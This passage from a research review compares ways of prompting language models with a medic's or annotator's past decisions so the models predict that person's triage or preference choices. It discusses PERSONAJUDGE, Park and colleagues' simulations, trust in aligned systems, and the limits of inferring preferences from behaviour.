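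Suppose the medic's profile is 60 for merit and 80 for urgency. Treating the comrade scores 90 for merit and 30 for urgency, and treating the negligent soldier scores 15 and 85. Their distances from the profile are 58 and 45, so the program selects treating the negligent soldier.

In the scoring design, the model gets a separate prompt for each attribute, containing the attribute's definition and five examples. For each option, it writes one sentence of reasoning, then a score from 0 to 100. Adams and colleagues chose the five examples by how similar their BERT embeddings were to the new question's, but required the set to include every score level. Five examples can cover even seven levels because each has two scored answers, which gives ten scores in total.

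In the other design, the prompt describes the target in words, such as "strongly demonstrates care". The five most similar examples each show the correct choice for that target, with a sentence of reasoning. The table gives accuracy with no examples and with five.

| Dataset | Model | Examples of choices | Change | Examples of scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIC | Llama 3.2 3B | 50.1% → 49.4% | −0.7 | 53.2% → 55.1% | +1.9 |
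| MIC | Mistral 7B | 54.1% → 53.7% | −0.4 | 55.8% → 56.2% | +0.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 51.1% → 48.5% | −2.6 | 54.4% → 55.2% | +0.8 |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 51.4% → 51.7% | +0.3 | 55.3% → 56.0% | +0.7 |

The researchers tested the two designs on different targets, so only the changes are comparable between them. They tested the scoring design on every possible target (117,649 for MIC and 3,125 for HelpSteer2), because once the model has scored the options, checking another target takes only arithmetic. The choice design needs a new prompt for each target, so they tested it on samples of 60 and 50 targets, respectively.

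Examples of scores helped slightly in all four comparisons. The standard deviation across targets was between 3 and 6 points, larger than any of the changes. Averaging over thousands of targets makes the results look very precise, but all the targets use the same 336 questions from MIC or 500 from HelpSteer2, so a gain of 0.4 points is less certain to recur with new questions. Examples of choices made little difference in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, they caused a loss of 2.6 points, which is probably more than chance because it is about three times its standard error if the 50 targets are treated as independent.

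All these systems were also weak, since picking at random between two options would score 50%. Using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, improved the scoring design from 59.0% to 68.4% on HelpSteer2, but only from 58.1% to 58.9% on MIC. These figures average five runs per question, so they are higher than those in the table. When given a description of the target but no examples, the larger model scored 54.8% on MIC and 57.2% on HelpSteer2. The researchers didn't test it with examples of choices, so the study can't show whether a stronger model would learn more from them.

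Scoring was also slow. When the target included all the attributes, it took 64 to 138 seconds per question on one graphics processor, compared with 6 to 9 seconds for a description of the target without examples. The extra time came from longer prompts, a separate prompt for each attribute, and software that forced the output into a fixed format. Two minutes is a long wait for someone who is bleeding, although faster hardware and shorter lists of attributes would shorten it.

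### Why scores might help where choices did not

One possible reason is that scores contain more information. A choice between two options carries at most one bit, while two scores on a seven-level scale carry up to $2\log_2 7$, or about 5.6 bits. A choice also doesn't show how each attribute contributed to it. If answer B was correct for a target of high care and low authority, B may have scored well on both or very well on one.

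Adams and colleagues suggest that the scores act as a rough rubric. The instruction to rate care from 0 to 100 doesn't show a model what the annotators would call a 17, but a few rated answers do. *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) supports this explanation in a different field. It gave models five worked examples written by GPT-5.4, each with a patient's history, some reasoning and the probability of disease. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model never gave a probability above 0.35 without the examples, but gave probabilities as high as 0.85 with them. Across models, the AUC for ranking sick patients above healthy ones rose from 0.563 to 0.648, where 0.5 is chance. Whether a patient has a disease is a matter of fact, though, so these examples did not need to convey anyone's values.

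A model's leanings may also interfere less when it scores answers than when it chooses one. When Adams and colleagues gave the models no target, they tended to choose answers that scored high on the moral values and on qualities such as helpfulness. Models given a description of the target still had trouble when it called for low values. The scoring design was about as accurate for low targets as for high ones. A model can give an unkind answer a low score for care, such as 10, without recommending it, and the program can pick that answer if the target is low.

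However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the score examples had to cover every level and Adams and colleagues describe no similar rule for the choice examples. If the five most similar questions all had the same kind of correct answer, the choice prompt would have been one-sided, like a prompt with only D2 and D5. A fairer test would use the same five questions in both designs.

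Reasons are unlikely to explain the difference, because both designs included them. For MIC, the researchers filled in a template with the annotators' rules of thumb. For HelpSteer2, they told a model how an answer had scored and had it complete a sentence explaining why. Neither kind of reason records why a particular person made a decision.

### Scores in battlefield triage

*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage*, a 2025 poster by Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, applies the scoring design to scenarios from the In the Moment programme. In one scenario, a patient who set off a bomb has massive bleeding from the abdomen, and one of his victims has moderate bleeding from the arm. A model without a target treats the bomber first because his bleeding is worse. With a high target for moral judgment, the programme's earlier name for merit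 focus, the system treats the victim first.

On average, the system's alignment score was 31% better than that of the model without a target. This improvement can't be attributed to the examples alone, because the baseline also lacked the attribute definitions, the scoring and the target itself. In a separate comparison that isolated the effect of the examples, adding them reduced the mean squared error of the model's scores. More accurate scores should lead to better choices, but this comparison doesn't show how many choices changed.

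The alignment score depends only on the average of a system's choices, so a high score doesn't mean that the system made the right choice in any particular case. The score is 1 minus the difference between the target and the average attribute value of the options the system chose. If the target is halfway up the scale, a system that picks the highest-scoring option in half of the cases and the lowest in the other half gets a perfect score, regardless of which cases those are.

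### Reasons and interface logs from real people

*PERSONAJUDGE* provides the most direct evidence on what to put in a real person's examples. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the more helpful reply in one task and the more harmless in the other. They could also answer "no preference" in both tasks. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and everyone judged 100 pairs per task, for a total of 4,200 judgments.

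The interface logged every click, scroll and mouse movement. The annotators later watched replays of their own sessions and explained aloud how they had understood the conversation, what they thought of each reply and why they chose as they did.

For each person and task, the researchers used 40 judgments as the example pool and kept 60 for testing. They drew one, two, four or eight examples at random, balancing them where possible so that each answer appeared equally often. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier, all now well behind the best available. The table shows how often the models matched the person's answer, averaged over models and numbers of examples.

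| What each example showed | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Choice | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Choice and interface log | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Choice, reasons and interface log | 46.9% | 51.0% |
| Choice and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |

Adding reasons to the choices improved accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness, though only the helpfulness gain was statistically significant. Interface logs reduced accuracy whether or not the examples also had reasons. The logs were long lists of events with coordinates and times, and it is hard to tell from a click what an annotator valued in a reply. A short summary, such as how often the annotator reread each reply, might work better, but the researchers did not test one.

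Among the combinations with significant gains on both tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples that included reasons did best. It scored 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points higher than without examples, and 55.8% on helpfulness, 5.8 points higher. These gains are probably partly due to luck, since this result was picked from 64 combinations of model, example content and number of examples. After the researchers corrected for testing all 64, only three gains on harmlessness and none on helpfulness remained significant.

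Accuracy barely rose after four examples. On harmlessness, it was 44.4% with one example, 47.2% with two, 50.0% with four and 50.3% with eight. On helpfulness, it was 49.1% with one, 51.1% with two, and 51.9% with both four and eight. On both tasks, accuracy was slightly lower with one example than with none. The examples were chosen at random, so this plateau may not hold when they are chosen to suit the new case.

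### Another person's examples, and the commonest answer

An example might help a model just by showing how the task works, no matter who made the decision. So the researchers also tested the models with examples from other annotators, keeping everything else the same. This comparison was possible for 84% of the test judgments, so its figures differ slightly from the averages above.

| Number of examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: another person's | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: another person's |
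|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |
| Average | 47.7% | 45.0% | 51.5% | 47.1% |

With eight examples, the person's own were about four points better than another person's on both tasks. The average differences were also significant, so the models learned something about the individuals. On helpfulness, another person's examples seem to have been slightly worse than none, although the two figures cover somewhat different sets of judgments.

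The models did not clearly beat a much simpler baseline that always guesses the person's most common answer. Averaged over all settings, they scored 1.9 points below the baseline on harmlessness and 4.2 points above it on helpfulness, and neither difference was significant. The best setting scored about eight points above the baseline on harmlessness and nine on helpfulness, but the researchers report no significance test for that comparison.

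They also looked at judgments in which the person disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged the same pair. These made up 20% of judgments on harmlessness and 23% on helpfulness. The models gave the person's exact answer in 37% of these harmlessness judgments and 36% of the helpfulness ones, only slightly better than the 33% expected from picking one of the three possible answers at random. Guessing the majority answer would score zero. The models were somewhat better at choosing the direction of the disagreement. When both the model and the person departed from the majority, they gave the same answer 62% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for chance.

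### Are reasons worth collecting?

Annotators took just under a minute to judge a pair and about five more minutes to explain their choice. Explaining 40 judgments would take more than three hours. Explaining eight would take around 40 minutes, which is manageable if every prompt uses the same eight examples. A project that picks different examples for each new case needs reasons for the whole pool, or at least for the decisions it selects most often.

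Instead of explaining one judgment, a person could make about five more in the same time. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, adding reasons helped but showing more than four examples hardly did, so reasons seem the better use of time there. But if a medic's record has no case where blame and urgency conflict, one decision on such a case would probably help more than reasons for D4 and D6.

In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) used longer prompts with 50 examples from one annotator, each containing the annotator's answer and written explanation. There were two tasks, with four annotators for each. In one, annotators said whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither. In the other, they rated on an 11-point scale how closely two sentences match.

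| What the model received | Statements: Qwen3 4B | Statements: Llama 3.2 3B | Ratings: Qwen3 4B | Ratings: Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 47.2% | 31.5% | 29.2% | 20.7% |
| A written profile based on the 50 examples | 49.2% | 33.8% | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| The 50 examples | 53.5% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 27.3% |
| Both | 54.5% | 41.2% | 41.5% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotator's answers | 63.8% | 51.2% | 45.0% | 45.0% |

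The examples helped much more than a summary of them, which suggests that the summary left out something useful. Fine-tuning worked even better, but it used hundreds of annotations per person. Chen, Hong and colleagues found that larger models narrowed the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on several measures. They did not test examples without explanations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the annotators' reasons.

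They also found that a single explanation reveals little about who wrote it. A classifier could identify which of four people had given an answer and explanation only 57% of the time, even after the researchers reduced the influence of the text being judged. When they averaged 50 of one person's responses, it was right 96% of the time. Explanations are mostly about the details of the case. A medic explaining D2 will mention the crash and the wounds, and it takes explanations of several decisions to see whether this medic repeatedly brings up blame.

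*PERSONAJUDGE* used replays to reduce the need to rely on memory, but acknowledges that an explanation given afterwards may still partly rationalise the choice. A medic could check the reasons in a prompt, much as patients can correct the values that P4 infers.

Examples can include reasons without the model having to give one. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, the model read the annotator's reasons but returned only its answer. Asking the model for a reason first can change its answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, doing so changed 21% of a Qwen model's choices, 30% of a Phi model's and 35% of a Gemma model's, compared with asking for the choice alone. When the models chose first and explained afterwards, 4%, 21% and 1% of the choices differed. The models also mentioned distance more often when they had to give reasons first, so the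 request may have made them focus on it.

Those changes were not necessarily improvements. If every example in a medic's prompt gives the reason before the choice, the model will probably also give its reason first, and that alone may change its choices. The prompts at the start of this section avoid this by putting the choice first and ending where the model must name a patient.

### How often the person gives each answer

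Balancing the examples, as *PERSONAJUDGE* did, guards against one-sided prompts but probably hides how often the person gives each answer. This is an inference, since *PERSONAJUDGE* did not test unbalanced examples. One annotator might have no preference in 10% of cases and another in 70%. With eight examples, the prompt for deciding whether there is a preference would show four cases with a preference and four without for both people.

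How often someone answers "no preference" seems to be a personal habit. Among the ten annotators who did both tasks, the rate in one task correlated strongly (0.73) with the rate in the other. The most-common-answer baseline uses only this kind of information and roughly matched the models, so leaving it out of a prompt discards valuable information.

Balanced examples partly corrected one fault in the models. Without examples, the models answered "no preference" only 0.1% to 4.0% of the time, while people gave that answer 43.9% of the time on harmlessness and 31.1% on helpfulness. With examples, the models' rates rose to between 10% and 20%, which was still too low. About half the examples in the first prompt showed no preference, so the models weren't just copying the proportion they saw.

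Much of the benefit on harmlessness may have come from this correction. Without examples, the models matched two of the annotators only 12% and 21% of the time, presumably because both usually had no preference. Examples raised those rates greatly. The results for the other 19 annotators look different.

| What each example showed | All 21 annotators | Without the two |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 48.2% |
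| Choice | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Choice and reasons | 50.5% | 50.6% |

Removing the people who gained most always lowers the average gain, so this calculation is somewhat biased against the method. Still, examples of choices alone barely improved accuracy for the other 19 people, while examples with reasons improved it by 2.4 points. Reasons therefore seem to give the models information beyond how often a person has no preference.

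A simple remedy is to keep the examples balanced but state the frequency in the prompt: "In 40 past cases, this person had no preference in 28." Another is to adjust the model's output. Suppose a model with balanced examples gives a probability $q$ for "no preference", and the person gives that answer in a share $\pi$ of all cases. If the model has treated the two answers as equally common, its adjusted odds are

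$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $q=0.4$, the adjusted probability $q'$ is 0.61 for the annotator whose rate is 70% and 0.07 for the one whose rate is 10%. But the models in *PERSONAJUDGE* still avoided "no preference" after seeing balanced examples, so the assumption is doubtful. A project should check the adjustment on decisions from the pool before using it on test cases.

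The medic's record raises the same problem. Suppose the medic treats the blameless patient first in 80% of cases that involve blame. A prompt that shows both outcomes equally often helps to show where the medic draws the line, but it makes the medic look more evenly divided than they are. The measured rate also depends on which cases the researcher collected. A halving procedure produces a fairly even split even if the medic nearly always favours the blameless patient in ordinary cases, so the rate should come from a random sample of ordinary cases.

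### The order of the examples

The order of the examples can also affect the result, but there is little evidence on this for human judgments. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) looked at how well language models predict disagreement between annotators. Arranging the examples in a planned sequence (a curriculum) instead of at random brought small gains on some datasets but not others, and order had little effect overall.

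Example order has larger effects in other tasks. In *OptiSeq* (2025), reordering three examples changed text classification accuracy by about 17 points, and the best order varied between models and between test cases. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit advertising, reports that order matters most when there are few examples and very little when there are many. Order therefore matters more in a prompt with two or three of the medic's decisions than in one with eight.

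No single order of examples is safe for every case, but it is easy to test whether the order matters. A program can try all six orders of three examples. Eight examples have 40,320 possible orders, but ten random ones are enough for a rough check. If the model chooses to treat the comrade first in five of them and the negligent soldier first in the other five, its answer depends on the order of the examples, and the medic should make the decision.

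## Testing whether the examples made the model more like the person

A model that matches 60% of a medic's decisions might have made the same choices without the examples, or with another medic's decisions in their place. To find out, a researcher keeps some of the medic's decisions out of the example pool and uses them only for testing. The researcher then changes one thing about the prompt at a time and counts how many of these held-out decisions the model matches.

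### Splitting the record and fixing the selector

Suppose the medic has answered 100 cases. The researcher might put 40 in the pool and hold out 60, as *PERSONAJUDGE* did for each annotator. A random split is fine if the medic answered all the cases in one afternoon. If the record covers years of service, holding out the latest decisions is closer to the real task of predicting what the medic will do next.

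Near-copies of a case should go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the model can copy an old answer, and its score won't show how it handles new cases. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, put each transcript in a language model's prompt, and had the model predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes. For a 2026 revision of the study, they compared every survey question with every interview question (54,694 pairs) and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question.

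The conclusion can depend on how strictly a researcher separates the examples from the held-out cases. In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues also tried prompts with people's other survey answers and game choices in place of interviews. They left out every answer in the same category as the question, and these prompts did worse than the interviews. In the revision, they left out only the questions the model had to answer, and survey answers did as well as interviews. They had also switched from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 5.5, so the looser rule may explain only part of the change. For the medic, the rule should depend on how the model will be used. If most new cases will resemble something in the record, the held-out cases should too.

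The researcher then fixes the selector's settings: the number of examples, the weight on attribute relevance, the embedding model and the prompt wording. The researcher can tune these within the pool by treating each pool decision in turn as the new case, but tuning them on the held-out decisions inflates the score through luck. If twenty selectors each produced coin-toss predictions on 60 cases, the best would still score about 62% on average.

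Whoever decides which attribute a held-out case is about should do so without seeing the medic's decision. Someone who knows that the medic treated the blameless patient first will find it easy to conclude that the case was about blame.

### Four comparisons

Each of the comparisons below uses the same held-out cases and rules out a different explanation for a good score. The scores are invented.

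| What predicts the medic's decisions | Correct out of 60 | What it would rule out if the selected examples did better |
|---|---|---|
| Model with selected examples | 36 | |
| Model with no examples | 30 | The model would have chosen this way anyway |
| Model with random examples from the same medic | 33 | Any of the medic's decisions would have helped as much |
| Model with another medic's decisions | 31 | The examples only taught the task, or how medics decide in general |
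| The medic's commonest answer, with no model | 35 | The model only learned which answer the medic usually gives |

The prompt without examples should keep the same instructions, so that only the examples differ. Comparing the two sets of answers also shows where the examples moved the model. In their revision, Park and colleagues compared each simulated person with a generic simulation that had no information about anyone. When the prompt contained only demographics, the simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61%. When it contained the person's interview and other survey answers, those figures were 64% and 73%. The fuller prompt therefore moved the model away from its default answers and toward the person's.

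Random examples should match the selected ones in number and layout. One draw might include D2 by luck, so the researcher should average over many draws. If the selected examples do no better than random ones, the selector adds nothing, though the medic's decisions may still help the model.

The fairest way to use another medic's decisions is to keep the selected cases and replace only what the target person did and said with what the other medic did and said. The two prompts are identical wherever both medics made the same choice for the same stated reason. They probably would have done so on D4 and D6, so the comparison depends on cases where medics' choices or reasons differ. It also needs several other medics, because any one of them may happen to think like the target person.

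For the last comparison, the researcher finds the medic's most common answer in the pool and applies it to every held-out case. In triage, this answer has to be a rule such as "treat the blameless patient first", because the patients differ between cases. In the invented results, the rule gets 35 cases right and the model gets 36, so the model may have learned little more than the medic's habit. Similarly, in *PERSONAJUDGE*, the annotators' own examples worked better than another person's but not clearly better than the most common answer.

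If the totals are close, it helps to look at the held-out cases in which the medic departed from the usual answer. A rule that always gives the most common answer gets all of these wrong, so a model that gets many of them right has learned something more. The model may still follow a different rule from the medic's, and detecting this requires specially written cases.

### How much 60 decisions can show

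The scores in the table are closer together than they look. If a model is right in a share $p$ of $n$ cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy is roughly

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The model with selected examples scored 60%, with an interval from 48% to 72%. Every other score in the table falls inside it.

| Held-out decisions | Interval at 50% accuracy | Interval at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
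| 20 | ±22 points | ±18 points |
| 60 | ±13 points | ±10 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 200 | ±7 points | ±6 points |
| 384 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many decisions. At a minute per case, 384 decisions would take a medic more than six hours, not counting the decisions needed for the pool. Running the model ten times on each case is no substitute, because it averages out the model's randomness but adds no decisions by the medic.

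Comparing two selectors on the same cases is easier than measuring either one's accuracy precisely. For example, selection by attribute relevance might get 36 of 60 cases right, while selection by scenario similarity gets 28.

| | Similarity right | Similarity wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance right | 27 | 9 |
| Relevance wrong | 1 | 23 |

The selectors had the same success on 50 of the 60 cases, so the comparison depends on the other ten. Relevance did better on nine of them. If the selectors were equally good, each of those ten would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would happen only about 2% of the time. If the same scores had come from two separate sets of 60 cases, the difference would have been 13 points with an interval of ±18, which is little evidence that either selector is better.

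Pairing the results by case helps here because the selectors rarely differ. If the totals were the same but there were 30 cases on which only one selector was right, split 19 to 11, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance would be about 20%. Researchers should keep the result for each case as well as the totals so that they can make the same calculation for every comparison in the earlier table.

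One person's record is still too short to detect small differences. *PERSONAJUDGE* found a gap of about four points between prompts with a person's own examples and prompts with someone else's. If exactly one of the two prompts is right in a fifth of cases, the interval around a four-point difference excludes zero only with about 480 held-out decisions or more.

Researchers can get that many decisions by pooling people, but the pooled result shows only whether the examples help people like these on average, and an average gain can hide losses for some people. Suppose 20 medics each have 60 held-out decisions, and the medics' gains average four points with a standard deviation of eight. Decisions by the same medic aren't independent, so the analysis should count each medic as one observation. The interval is then 4 ± 3.7 points, which suggests that the method works on average.

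Chance alone would give the individual gains a standard deviation of about 5.8 points if, again, only one prompt is right in a fifth of the cases. Subtracting the variance due to chance from the observed variance (64 − 33) leaves a standard deviation of about 5.6 points for real differences between medics. If those differences follow a bell curve, the examples make the model worse for nearly a quarter of the medics. The test can't identify those medics because each medic's result is too noisy.

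### Self-agreement as a yardstick

If the medic would decide some of the cases differently next week, a model can't be expected to match every decision. Self-agreement, or how often the medic gives the same answer to the same case, shows how consistent the medic is and therefore how well a model could be expected to predict the decisions.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how consistently people decide the same case, using cases much like triage. They asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers varied which patient was on the left and the order of the patients' features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

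They defined stability as the share of repeats on which a person chose the patient that person usually chose. In the larger of their two experiments, which analyzed 52 people, average stability was at least 99% on the three cases that nearly everyone answered alike. On the three cases that divided people, it was 86% to 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five people never changed their answer to a repeated case.

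People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. They took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, and they changed their minds more often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. These close calls are the most important cases in a triage test, so self-agreement should be measured on the test cases themselves or on others that are just as hard. Including many cases like D4 would make the medic look more consistent than they are on close calls.

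Boerstler and colleagues also give an idea of how much people differ in the way they decide. They fitted statistical models to people's choices and compared the models' predictions over all possible pairs of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs on average, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Another person's examples should therefore do fairly well, and a lead of a few percentage points for the person's own examples may be a reasonable result.

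Models fitted to different sessions of the same person disagreed partly because each session had few choices to fit. When the researchers replaced the person's choices with those of a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. The comparison between people used all of each person's sessions, so it had less of this noise, and the real gap between same-person and different-person agreement is probably larger than the measured 6.2 points.

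Park and colleagues build self-agreement into the score. Their participants took the survey again two weeks later, and the researchers divided the model's accuracy for each person by that person's self-agreement:

$$\text{normalised accuracy}=\frac{\text{share of answers the model matches}}{\text{share of answers the person repeats}}$$

In the 2024 version, the model matched 68.85% of people's answers on average, and people repeated 81.25% of their own, a ratio of 0.85. The ratio was 0.71 when prompts contained only demographics and 0.70 when they contained a short self-description.

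A normalised accuracy of 0.85 sounds closer to perfect than it is, because guessing doesn't score zero. Random guesses would be right on 27% of the survey questions, which already gives 0.33. On triage cases with two patients, a coin toss would score 0.63 against a self-agreement of 80%. A more informative measure is how much of the distance between a simple baseline and the person's self-agreement the model covers:

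$$\text{share of gap closed}=\frac{\text{model}-\text{baseline}}{\text{self-agreement}-\text{baseline}}$$

In the revised study, the fullest prompts matched 73% of people's answers, demographics alone matched 61%, and people repeated 80% of their own answers. Dividing by that 80% gives a normalised accuracy of 0.91 for the fullest prompts and 0.76 for demographics alone. The fullest prompts closed 12 of the 19 percentage points between demographics alone and people's own consistency, or 63% of the gap. For the medic, a sensible baseline is the best score among the four comparisons.

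A model's accuracy can exceed the person's self-agreement. If a medic choosing between two patients picks the same one nine times in ten, two separate answers agree with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$, since both can be the usual choice or both the unusual one. A model that always names the usual choice is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is $0.9/0.82\approx1.10$. A model that scores 1.0 may therefore still have room to improve.

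Self-agreement also doesn't show whether the test resembles what people actually do. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from the revised study's fullest prompts were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average participant's choice for everyone was off by 0.28, and people's own repeat choices differed by 0.21. The prompts therefore gave no advantage in the games, although they predicted opinions well. A medic's answers to written cases could also be easier to predict than what the medic does in an emergency, although McVay and colleagues report that attribute assessments did predict the order of treatment and evacuation decisions in virtual-reality triage.

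### Trust and delegation in the In the Moment tests

McVay and colleagues tested whether medics would more readily delegate to a system that decides as they do. They recruited 75 military participants, 52 of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64.

The researchers first assessed each participant's attributes from their answers to triage cases. They then chose the targets most and least aligned with that participant. The participant saw decisions from a system steered toward each target and from a baseline system, and rated how much they trusted each decision-maker. An alignment score measured how closely the decisions shown matched the participant's own in the assessment.

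Participants trusted the better-aligned systems more. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems were aligned on one attribute (63 people, 189 ratings) and 0.23 when they were aligned on several (64 people, 256 ratings). Both results are statistically clear, but alignment accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust, which is modest for a design that deliberately includes the worst-matching target. Some of the remaining variation is presumably because some people trust any system more than others do.

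The delegation result looks much stronger. When participants had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. The analysis covers 256 observations, four per person. Even if each person's choices were completely redundant, the interval would be only about ±9 points, so chance doesn't explain the preference. Kitware describes the Phase 2 goal as raising the preference for aligned systems over baselines from 60% to 85%, which this result matches. But participants couldn't keep the decision for themselves, so the result doesn't show how many medics would delegate if they were free to refuse.

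It is unclear whether the system in these tests used examples. McVay and colleagues don't name it, and say only that the alignment results held across language models such as Mistral and DeepSeek. Some of the paper's co-authors are researchers at Kitware, which says its Phase 1 triage system used few-shot learning. But Ravichandran and colleagues describe another Kitware tool that aligned models through descriptions alone. If the tested system did use examples, they may well have been scored cases like those Adams and colleagues used, which contain nothing about the participant.

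Either way, the design can't isolate the effect of the examples, because the aligned and misaligned systems had different targets and no reported condition removed or replaced the examples while keeping the target the same. The tests are evidence that medics prefer a system that decides more as they do, whatever method made it do so.

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same result from a pilot for the programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training. Participants made triage choices and then judged AI decisions that either matched their own or did not. Matching decisions raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87 ($p=0.02$). Leaving out the AI's explanations seemed to lower trust, but the effect was not significant ($p=0.10$). In Cohn and colleagues' study of 32 clinicians, however,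 a closer match did not significantly predict trust.

People may also react to the fact that a machine is deciding. In the British trials, Dstl let participants review decisions by a "medic" who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and revealed only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

A similar trial could isolate the effect of examples. Each medic would compare two systems that use the same model and instructions. One system's prompt would contain the medic's own past decisions, and the other's would contain another medic's decisions on the same cases. Both systems would decide the medic's held-out cases, and the medic would choose between them without knowing which was which. Counting how often each system matched the medic's decisions would show whether the medic's own examples made the model decide more like the medic. The medic's choice would show whether the difference was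 large enough to affect delegation.

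## Whether the model imitates the person or only the choices

Suppose such a trial succeeds, and a model given the medic's own examples matches more of the medic's decisions than a model given someone else's. The score doesn't show what the model took from the examples. There are three possibilities, and each needs different evidence. The model may have copied surface patterns, for instance by picking whichever patient the text calls a passenger or a bystander. It may be able to predict the medic's choices in kinds of cases that the examples leave out. Or it may decide for the medic's reasons, so that whatever would change the medic's mind would also change the model's answer.

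| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The model copies surface patterns | Its answer changes with the wording, the setting or the order of the patients, when none of these matters to the medic |
| The model predicts the medic in new kinds of case | It matches held-out decisions that differ in kind from the examples, and beats the baselines on them |
| The model decides for the medic's reasons | The same changes to a case alter both the medic's choice and the model's, and the medic recognises those features as the reasons |

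Testing a model on randomly held-out decisions may not show whether it is copying or predicting. If the record describes every blameless patient as a passenger or a bystander, a model that relies on those words will score as well as one that has learned the medic's view of blame.

### What the six decisions leave open

Two rules fit all six of the medic's decisions. Under the first, the medic treats the worse wound first and considers blame only when the wounds are equal. Under the second, blame outranks severity, so the medic treats a blameless patient before a blameworthy one whatever their wounds. In none of the recorded decisions is the patient with the worse wound also the one more to blame, and under both rules affiliation decides D1 and D3. But the rules give opposite answers in the new case, where the soldier who is bleeding more heavily is also the one at fault.

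The same tie arises with other rules. Suppose the medic ranks severity, blame and affiliation in a strict order, and the highest-ranked consideration that separates the patients decides. There are six possible orders, and all six fit the record because the considerations never conflict in the recorded decisions. The three orders that put blame above severity pick the comrade, and the other three pick the negligent soldier. A hundred more decisions of the same kind would leave that split unchanged, but one decision in which blame and severity conflict would rule out half of the orders.

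If the medic's record doesn't settle a case, a model that has to answer must rely on something else, such as its own tendencies or what its training data contained about medics. Its answer may well be right, since this medic may think as most medics do, but the examples would not be the reason.

Even the correct ranking would not reveal the medic's reasons. In D5, the medic may have made the bomber wait because he deserved to wait, or because he might still have been dangerous. People who want the same thing for different reasons can need different responses. In interviews for *Patients' Preferences for Participation in Treatment Decision-Making at the End of Life*, some people with advanced cancer wanted a more decisive role because they wanted control over their own lives, and others because they felt responsible for the decision and did not want to burden the physician. The study concludes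 that the first group needs information and freedom to choose, while the second needs a shared view of who is responsible for what.

### Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

A researcher who could see what the medic would do in every possible case could easily tell whether blame outranks severity. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that even this knowledge would not determine the medic's preferences.

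They split a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what the person wants. The planner $p$ turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The behaviour itself is a policy $\pi$, which assigns an action to each situation:

$$p(R)=\pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out both $p$ and $R$. Any reward function at all can fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ regardless. In terms of probability, the chance of the behaviour given a reward function is

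$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_{p}P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p)$$

and nobody can calculate it without first assuming $P(p)$, how likely each way of reasoning is.

For the medic, three odd explanations fit every decision, past and future:

- The medic values exactly the actions they take, and always does what they value most.
- The medic values the opposite, and always does what they value least.
- The medic values nothing, and acts from habit.

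Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Each of the odd explanations needs little more than a program for the behaviour itself, so they are all close to the simplest possible. There is also a reversed twin for every sensible explanation. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

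$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

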